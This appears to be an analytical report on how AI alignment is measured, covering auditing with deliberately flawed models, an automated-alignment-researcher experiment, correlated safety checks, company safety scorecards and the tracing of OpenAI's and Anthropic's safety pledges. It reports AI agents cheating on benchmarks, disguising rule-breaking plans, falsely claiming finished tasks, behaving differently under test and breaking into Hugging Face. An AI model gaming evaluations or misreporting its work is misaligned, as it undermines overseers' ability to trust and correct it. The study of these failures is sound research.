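Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found the proposal reasonable but doubted that the test models would resemble the cases he fears most. Current models are bad at hiding secret aims, so auditors can often expose those aims just by provoking the models in various ways. He doesn't expect that to work on the systems that worry him. Another reader of *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* added that an advanced system might exploit its auditors' blind spots. Even if agents found every planted flaw,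 this reader would hesitate to conclude from a passed audit that a new model was aligned.

This objection seems more serious to me because better statistics can't address it. Researchers can make flawed models that hide their aims more skilfully, but they can't yet compare those models with the future systems they are supposed to represent.

Fabien Roger, who works at Anthropic, thinks most of the difficulty and value lie in building good model organisms. He expects a technique to find a given flaw either nearly always or almost never, so he cares little about a rise in the detection rate from 50% to 60%. He would rather see researchers build flawed models on which every existing technique fails, then develop techniques that clearly work on them. Marks agrees that building the models is the hard part but takes gradual improvements more seriously.

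If Roger is right, an average success rate doesn't show whether repeating an audit would find more flaws. An average of 50% could mean that an agent has an even chance of finding each flaw, in which case five independent audits would together find about 97% of them. It could also mean that the agent always finds the same half of the flaws. Five audits would then still find only 50%, and a list of the kinds of flaw the agent misses would be more useful than the average.

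### Whether misalignment is measurable at all

The philosopher Travis LaCroix goes further than these critics. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), he argues that measuring degrees of misalignment is "impossible in principle" for sufficiently complex objectives.

LaCroix says that measuring how far a system is from its true objective requires formalising that objective. Developers usually can't do this, so they train systems on proxies. The stated purpose of predictive policing software, for example, is to reduce crime. Nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where the police already patrol. If developers had a reliable measure of the gap between the proxy and the true objective, they could use it to design a better proxy. They have no such measure, so LaCroix concludes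 that benchmarking is circular for complex alignment problems, though he allows that it may be feasible for simple, well-specified tasks.

The argument gives a good reason to doubt that anyone can measure the whole gap, but a partial measurement can be useful. People can recognise many failures without being able to define success. For example, an editor who can't define a good summary can recognise an invented quotation in a bad one. LaCroix himself can explain how arrest records mislead the software, so he knows something about the gap in that case. In an auditing game, researchers know at least one way the model is misaligned because they caused that misalignment.

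Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, offer a mathematical way to measure part of the gap. They replace the single objective with a large collection of specific requirements. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far it departs from human driving on ordinary roads, and another might limit collisions in rare hazards. Each requirement has its own test situations, a loss (a measure of how badly the system does) between 0 and 1, and a highest acceptable average loss, τ. If the system's average loss is r, then

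violation = (max(r − τ, 0))²

A system gets no extra credit for beating a limit, so very smooth driving on ordinary roads can't make up for hitting pedestrians. The "mis-alignment gap" is then

G = average violation over all requirements − average violation over the training requirements

A large positive gap means that training results overstate how well the system does in general. A small gap is reassuring only if the system also does well on the training requirements, since it could do equally badly in training and in general.

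Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that testers can estimate G from random samples, however complex the system is. To get within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε²

new requirements, with 1/ε test cases for each, and to test the same number of draws from the training requirements. For an accuracy of 0.1 with 95% confidence, that means 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 test cases in total.

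An accuracy of 0.1 is too coarse to catch some serious violations, because squaring makes them smaller. A system that exceeded the limit by 0.3 on every new requirement would have an average squared violation of only 0.09, which an error of 0.1 could hide. For an accuracy of 0.01, the same method would need about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million test cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a method that needs fewer test cases, but somebody would still have to write the requirements.

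Testers can measure misalignment against a given collection of requirements. LaCroix could reply that this only moves the problem to choosing the collection, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua agree remains an open challenge. If nobody thinks to include a requirement about deceiving auditors, no sample will contain one. The guarantee also assumes that the model behaves in the test cases as it would in the situations they represent, but a model that recognizes it is being tested can behave differently.

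A small measured gap between a proxy and what people value doesn't rule out disaster. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that any misspecification, however slight, allows for a catastrophic proxy. Such a proxy can match what people value almost everywhere and differ only around the outcome they would consider worst. But the proof shows only that these proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one.

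LaCroix's practical advice is more convincing than his claim of impossibility. He wants people deciding whether to deploy a system to weigh its potential harms and benefits under uncertainty, and to ask whether it is aligned enough, and for whom. Test scores alone can't settle this, but they can still inform the decision, as measurements of side effects do for medicines.

### Automated alignment researchers

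Developers already use measured failures to improve their training methods, and AI models can now do some of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten such failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants) and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents worked on small open models that still had plenty of room to improve.

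For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method, train the small model for about 30 minutes, and get a score. It then shared the result so the others could build on it. The rules banned using benchmark data or answers copied from a stronger model.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark:

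closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A model that improves from 60% to 90% on a benchmark has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which made it harder to do well by exploiting a single benchmark. A method with fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.4, although the ordinary average is 0.57, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets zero. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, their gains did not generalise.

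For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the methods did better in nearly all the automated audits. Greater general ability probably doesn't explain these results, because the same model was compared with and without the method.

Chen and colleagues say that general ability was largely preserved, which is somewhat generous. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers' check for lost ability could miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points.

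For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

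Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the humans could not see their results and try again. For each failure, the agents' best method was also the top scorer of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans had about four ideas. The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If all methods were equally good and the random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 would look about 8 points better than it really was, and the best of four about 3 points better. Luck could therefore explain a small lead over the humans but not a large one.

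The best human and automated methods for reducing deception shared the core idea of training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. The agents' advantage may have come more from rapid trial and error than from better ideas. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, but the agents had already read much of the same literature. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a human researcher about $150, so it makes sense to leave this sort of search to agents even if their ideas are ordinary.

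Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. However, it had already received some training on alignment-related data, and the audit covered only the failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic could drop the rest of its alignment training.

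A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiments, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Some agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

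Chen and colleagues also admit that the results may not extend to problems without a benchmark or an automated audit. They didn't test whether the fixes would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment much slower. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

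### Checks that fail together

Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because of a warning from the UK AI Security Institute. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They think this could happen even if the AIs doing the research weren't trying to sabotage anything.

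The trouble comes from tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about a future system. If developers train agents on human approval of such work, the agents learn to produce work that looks right to people, and the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to check for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent naming a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

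In most fields, later research exposes errors, but an AI company might rely on a mistaken safety case and deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

Even correct studies can add up to a misleading safety case. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Together, the papers are strong evidence if they are independent, but they may provide little evidence if all ten assume the same wrong theory of how models behave. Agents with the same weights and training data could also share errors, as could human reviewers with the same biases.

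The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose that three checks each miss 20% of serious flaws. If they fail independently, the share of flaws that all three miss is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

If they all miss the same flaws, it is 20%. For a case in between, suppose that 10% of flaws are invisible to every check because of a shared mistaken assumption. Each check must then miss about 11.1% of the other flaws to reach 20% overall, and together the three miss

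0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 10.1%

Now suppose that one new model in ten has a serious flaw and that the checks never raise a false alarm. If m is the share of flaws that all three checks miss, the chance that a model is flawed after passing them all is

0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9)

| How the checks fail | Flaws missed by all three | Chance that a model which passes is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8% | 0.09% |
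| With a shared blind spot for 10% of flaws | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| Always together | 20% | 2.2% |

Someone who wrongly assumed independence could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about 24. Adding more checks of the same kind wouldn't help much, because ten checks with the shared blind spot would still miss 10% of flaws, whereas ten independent checks would miss only about one in 10 million. Testing each check separately wouldn't reveal the problem, since the individual miss rate is 20% in every row.

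Bowkis and colleagues give plausible reasons to expect correlated errors but don't measure the correlation. Their examples of current errors include Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claiming to have finished a task in 29% of samples. They admit that many errors like these are still relatively easy to catch. Human researchers share assumptions too, so the question is how much worse automation makes the problem.

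The success of Anthropic's automated researchers doesn't refute this argument, because the experimenters could use benchmarks to check whether each fix had worked. But the argument also applies to parts of the experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, reviewed the code before training and confirmed suspected cases of cheating. Another Claude model was both investigator and judge in the main audits. If these models share blind spots, the real rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4%, and the audits could have missed faults in the trained models.

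Researchers could use model organisms to help measure this overlap, by running several auditing methods on the same flawed models and counting the flaws that every method misses. If three methods all missed the same 20% of flaws, the chance of seeing no joint failures on 20 independently chosen test models would be about 1%. If the shared blind spot were 10%, that chance would be about 12%, and reducing it below 5% would take about 30 models. By Marks's estimate, building those 30 would take 45 to 90 person-months. Greenblatt's doubt would still apply, because the test could reveal shared blind spots only for the kinds of flaw that someone had thought to plant.

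## Scorecards that grade AI companies

Scorecards try to judge AI companies themselves. A test can establish that an alignment method works, but not whether companies use it or what they do when the results are bad. One of the most detailed scorecards is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI, and campaigns for AI regulation.

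### How the AI Safety Index works

The index's fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute collected evidence until 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a survey it sent to the companies. It sorted this evidence into 37 indicators in six domains.

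| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Share of total score per indicator, if weights are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release | 2.8% |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, user privacy, military use | 1.9% |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Risk thresholds, who has authority over risk decisions | 4.2% |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling very advanced AI, published research | 4.2% |
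| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | 4.2% |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing how models should behave, reporting incidents | 1.7% |

Seven reviewers (six academics and the head of a youth advocacy group) read the evidence and gave each company letter grades by domain, though not every reviewer graded every domain. The grades run from A+ (4.3 points) through A (4.0), A- (3.7) and B+ (3.3) down to F (0). The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

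The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could base a governance grade mainly on a company's legal structure and another mainly on how the company treats whistleblowers. The percentages in the table are therefore only a guide. With equal weights, legal structure would count two and a half times as much as any single item in information sharing, because the governance domain has fewer indicators.

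### The grades in 2026

Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Average of the six letters | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
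| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.47 |
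| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The published scores don't match the published letters. Anthropic's six letters give

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

while its published score is 2.66. The likely explanation is that the institute averages the exact domain scores and rounds down only when it converts a score to a letter. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ (2.3) although it is much closer to a B- (2.7), and xAI's 0.65 became an F although a D- is worth 0.7. Rounding down would make the average of the letters too low for every company, and it is too low for all nine.

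An F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7, so two companies with an F can differ more than two with any other grade. Small differences in rank therefore mean little. For example, Z.ai is 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud in the published scores but about 0.1 behind when scores are calculated from the letter grades.

The institute also found that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did less on safety than their rhetoric suggested, and called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Reviewers contrasted the public statements of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, with Google's political conduct, which one reviewer described as largely uncooperative. They criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, for changing its position on an Illinois law within a month, and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fund. Musk had personally supported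 an earlier Californian bill, but xAI was silent on most policy questions.

This is good evidence that what leaders say about danger doesn't predict how their companies lobby, but much weaker evidence about technical work. Google DeepMind has the second-longest list of safety papers of the nine companies, regardless of how Google lobbies. A company may also oppose a safety law because it considers the law badly written.

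### How much of the index concerns alignment

Published technical research is one of four indicators in existential safety, which is one of six domains. With equal weights it accounts for

1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24 ≈ 4%

of the overall score. If a company went from an F to an A on research and nothing else changed, its score would rise by 4/24, or about 0.17 points. That is less than the difference between a C and a C+.

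The evidence behind this indicator is mostly a count of publications. From the start of 2023 to the end of May 2026, the institute's list has 46 entries for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI, 9 for Meta, 4 for Alibaba Cloud and none for the other four companies. The list includes research that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks from misuse or misalignment, and leaves out capabilities research and papers on hallucinations. Like Finke's count, it gives every paper the same weight. Reviewers could consider more than the totals, but the index doesn't require them to test a method or check whether anyone else has.

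The other three existential safety indicators cover a company's strategy for very advanced AI, its monitoring of models used inside the company, and its support for outside researchers. Monitoring is the closest of these to a check on alignment, but the reviewers graded what companies had published about their monitoring, not how much misbehaviour it caught. An A in the domain requires an evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards. Among the nine companies, the institute found no published plan that gives a number for the risk of losing control.

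Four of the nine indicators in current harms are benchmarks or sets of benchmarks. Together, these four make up about 7% of the total at equal weights. They measure how models behave, but earlier evidence showed that many safety benchmarks largely track general ability.

Reviewers did comment on alignment methods. One objected to relying mainly on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". That is true, but a company that detects a flaw before release can still retrain the model or withhold it. One reviewer also considered alignment inadequate as a primary strategy, saying that some of the worst harms so far, such as chatbots contributing to psychosis or suicide, arguably come from alignment working "too well". This is an odd use of "alignment", since developers don't intend their chatbots to feed delusions. Both comments are informed opinions about strategy, and neither is based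 on comparing models with and without a given alignment method.

The overall score also includes stated concern, because one information-sharing indicator covers whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and tell outsiders about them. Anyone comparing a company's stated concern with its overall score, to check whether concern matches action, would therefore be counting some of that concern as action.

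### Changes since summer 2025

The Future of Life Institute published an earlier edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), in July 2025. A two-page summary of that edition, the *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), uses the same scale as the later edition, with an A+ at 4.3 and an F at 0. Both editions average six domains with equal weight.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
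| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

Six of the seven scores rose, but the measure changed as well. Only four of the six reviewers from 2025 returned in 2026, and three others joined them. The list of indicators grew from 33 to 37. The 2026 edition added major safety incidents and military use to current harms, and it graded lobbying under information sharing instead of governance.

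To see how much a change of panel could matter, suppose that five reviewers grade each domain and that their grades for the same company have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, or about two steps on the scale. If their errors are independent, the standard error of an overall score is

0.7 / √(5 × 6) ≈ 0.13

and a change between two editions would have to exceed about 0.35 to stand out from chance. Only xAI's fall is that large. The true spread is unknown because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A reviewer who is strict in every domain would make the scores less certain than this, while the four reviewers who served both times should make the change between editions more reliable.

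The trend in grades also depends on which edition the comparison starts from. Since the December 2025 edition, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have dropped to a lower grade and only Meta has risen. DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F within a year. Changes in the evidence or in the reviewers' standards seem at least as likely to explain this as a rapid improvement and decline in its safety practices.

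Anthropic's total barely changed, but its domain grades are hard to interpret. Its governance grade fell from an A- to a B in a year when it published a whistleblowing policy, as the institute had recommended. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from a C to a B- even though it had weakened its pledge to pause development, which a reviewer thought had damaged such frameworks across the industry. Other things changed in both domains, so the grades may be defensible, but a reader can't tell why from the letter grades alone.

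The existential safety grades changed least and are probably the clearest result. No company scored above a D in 2025, and the best grade in 2026 was a D+. OpenAI rose from an F to a D+, but reviewers still found that none of the three leading companies had an explicit strategy for controlling the systems they hope to build.

### Limits of the index

The institute admits it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It relies mainly on public information, so it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little about its practices. It left out spending on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because companies rarely disclose it. It also says the index may undervalue safety culture, and that documented incidents and benchmarks probably understate current harms.

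As with incident counts, openness can hurt a company's assessment. OpenAI was the only one of the nine companies to explain how its outside testing related to internal use of its model. It said outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess risks earlier, a criticism that a less open company would have avoided.

Scorecards are also limited by when their evidence was collected. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment on evidence up to 3 June, before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Reviewers also could not consider breaches by Anthropic's models, which the company had not yet disclosed. Both companies' grades may have been right on the evidence available in June. But a C+ for risk assessment gave readers no way to foresee this kind of failure, because reviewers could judge only the testing that companies had described.

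The report is also inconsistent in places. OpenAI has an overall C+ in one passage but a C in the table. The institute writes that no company exceeds a C- on existential safety, while the best grade in the table is a D+. Both can be true, but most readers would conclude from the institute's statement that at least one company had earned a C-.

Two of the ten indicators in information sharing involve the institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the December 2025 edition on the institute's website. The same page lists the statement among the institute's projects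 and mentions that the chief executive of Z.ai had signed it.

A company could reasonably think the ban is a bad idea and still take great care over safety, so this indicator measures agreement with the institute's politics at least as much as good practice. If all indicators had equal weight, going from an F to an A on both this indicator and the survey indicator would add only about 0.13 points to the overall score, but that is far more than the 0.01 that separates Z.ai, which answered the survey, from Alibaba Cloud, which did not. The survey may affect the overall score more than its own indicator suggests, because the answers also served as evidence for other grades.

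### The case for grading anyway

The Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward profits over safety, and that a public comparison can counter this by putting companies' reputations at stake. It says it set no fixed weights because experts should be able to emphasise what they consider most important. It gave reviewers fixed standards for each letter grade so that companies would not be graded relative to one another, and it followed the same search procedures for every company.

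For a scorecard with this purpose, precise scores matter less than whether companies respond. Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. Companies have followed only some of the institute's 2025 recommendations. Anthropic now has a public whistleblowing policy, but Google DeepMind still does not, and Z.ai still has no safety framework of its own, despite the institute urging it to publish one. The index may have had little to do with Anthropic's policy, because California has since required large AI developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

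The institute's president, Max Tegmark, draws a harsher conclusion from the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes him saying the companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". The index gives some support to the claim that they lack adequate plans. It can't show how close they are to catastrophe, since that depends on how hard alignment is and how well current methods work.

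### Other company ratings

Several other projects rate AI companies, but they overlap with the index. SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute took its safety framework indicators and some evidence from SaferAI, though its own reviewers decided the grades. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, tracked what leading companies did to avert catastrophic risks until its last update in September 2025. The institute's staff built their list of safety papers from his, adding later papers and more companies.

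If all three ranked the same company first, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations. A paper missing from Stein-Perlman's list could also be missing from the index, just as several automated audits can miss the same problem.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies only on how much they disclose about their models and practices, so relying on disclosure suits its purpose. In 2025 the Stanford team again asked companies to report on themselves, but companies engaged less than before, and the team had to gather the information itself for six of them, including Anthropic and xAI. A low score is direct evidence that outsiders can't check a company's work, but the index doesn't measure how good that work is.

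### Scoring pledges to the White House

A scorecard can rely much less on its reviewers' judgement. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked all 16 companies against public evidence up to the end of 2024.

They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text. A company got a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the excerpt described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

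OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, and the average was about 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the pledges caused these results, and they recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment.

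Even with yes-or-no questions, the two researchers initially agreed on only 75.6% of the scores. If both gave out points about 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about 50% by chance alone. Their agreement beyond chance was therefore about

(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

on a scale where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues call the agreement substantial, but 0.51 usually counts as moderate. They blame much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments. For example, the companies promised to protect children, without saying from what or how.

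Safety research is even less prominent here than in the AI Safety Index, with one of 30 indicators, or 3.3% of the score. Twelve of the 16 companies got the point, with Apple scoring the same as Anthropic. Amazon got it for developing and sharing tools for safeguards and safety evaluations. The indicator shows whether a company publishes any safety research, but not how much it publishes or how useful the work is.

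Four indicators concern ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, and companies whose models generate neither, including Anthropic, got all four points by default. Without these four indicators, Anthropic would have 20 out of 26 points, or 76.9%, and would be practically level with Google.

A company can also miss a point simply because it didn't disclose something. Wang and colleagues used only companies' own disclosures, which they consider fair because each company then controls its score. But a company may have good reasons to reveal little about the security of its model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero according to the text.

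The average for weight security is 17% in the study's summary and 22.9% in its results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which has a score of zero in the text but 100% in a table. The average is 16.7% with the first score and 22.9% with the second. Readers can trace this error because the study shows a score for every company on every indicator. Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute could trace a disputed domain grade this way.

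A drawback of this openness is that Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for constructive steps even when their other conduct conflicted with those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index could take such contradictions into account. They judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

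## Following safety pledges to what was done

Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments as they stood at a single date. Following one pledge from its first wording to its outcome takes longer, but it reveals conditions and revisions that a yes-or-no score omits. It also tests fairly directly whether stated concern leads a company to spend or give up anything.

### How to trace a pledge

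Checking a pledge starts with its exact wording, preferably in a dated copy, because companies often replace the old page when they change a policy. The pledge may have a deadline, or conditions that must hold before the company has to act. It should also imply some action that an outsider could observe and that someone independent of the company could check. Later versions can change any of these terms, so they are worth comparing line by line.

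Suppose a company promises to devote "substantial computing power" to safety "as our models approach dangerous levels". This promise is hard to break because it sets no amount, threshold or date. If the company instead promised to publish the computing hours its alignment team used each quarter, with an accountant's signature, anyone could tell within months whether it had kept the promise.

Some pledges end up neither kept nor broken. A company that promises to stop under certain conditions can withdraw the promise before those conditions arise, and outsiders then lose an assurance they may have been relying on.

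### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to the effort.

People often shorten this pledge to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, but "to date" fixed the amount at the level of July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had by then secured enough chips for 100 units of work a year, and its capacity doubled annually. If the team could use 20 units every year, its share would fall from 20% to 1.25% by July 2027, when capacity would be 1,600 units. If the 20 units were a total for all four years, the team would average 5 a year. The announcement fits both readings, and OpenAI published no usage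 figures to show which one it followed.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team within days, less than 11 months after announcing it, and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

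OpenAI very probably broke its compute pledge, though the pledge covered four years and the company could in theory have made up the difference through other alignment teams. Nobody outside the company could check this, and what we know comes from a departing leader and anonymous sources. The deadline for the technical goal is July 2027. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable.

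The team still produced some useful research. Its best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), asked how people could supervise a model more capable than themselves. The researchers used a small model, roughly at the level of GPT-2, as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They had it label examples, trained GPT-4 on those often mistaken labels, and compared the result with GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Their measure was

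gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 84%, and a student trained with correct labels 90%, the student has recovered 24 of the 30 points, or 80% of the gap. On language tasks, plain training recovered about half of the gap. The figure rose to nearly 80% when training favored GPT-4's own confident answers over the supervisor's. It was far lower for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train their products.

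In June 2024, after the team had gone, OpenAI also published a model that criticises code and catches more bugs than paid human reviewers, and a study that searched GPT-4's internal activity for 16 million patterns that people might be able to interpret. A company can therefore break a resource pledge and still produce real technical results. We don't know what the team would have found with the compute it expected.

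### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The company committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

This pledge had a condition but no deadline, and Anthropic itself judged whether the condition held. The first version allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the danger openly if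 it did.

The policy did lead Anthropic to take burdensome precautions. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections of the policy's third level, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. But it never announced a pause under the 2023 clause.

In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared 12 companies' frameworks and found conditions for halting development in eight of them, including Anthropic's. xAI's framework had no such conditions, although its founder, Elon Musk, has long warned about the dangers of AI.

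Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the commitment to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new condition would be even harder for outsiders to check than the old one, because they would have to know how far ahead Anthropic's unreleased models were of everyone else's.

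Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, while a company that had stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also said that the danger thresholds had proved ambiguous in practice, and that one company could not put some of the strongest safeguards in place without government help.

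Critics replied that a pledge to pause is worth having only if it holds when rivals are close, since that is when a company most wants to continue. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that without sharp thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment when people would become alarmed. Axios reported that the reviewers for the AI Safety Index described such changes as "moving the goalposts".

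A pause by one of several close competitors would probably not delay dangerous systems by much, so Anthropic may be right about the effects of pausing alone. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it made the promise anyway. The critics have the better case on the pledge's value to outsiders, who could have relied on it only if Anthropic kept it under competitive pressure.

The new version does contain promises that are easier to trace. Anthropic now publishes goals for its safeguards and regular Risk Reports. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in the first of these reports and found in May that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, how coarse its questions were and how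 they were framed. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

Anthropic kept its promise to publish a report, but METR found part of the report's argument inadequate. A policy with only a pause clause might never have exposed that weakness, because nobody would have seen the reasoning behind a decision to continue.

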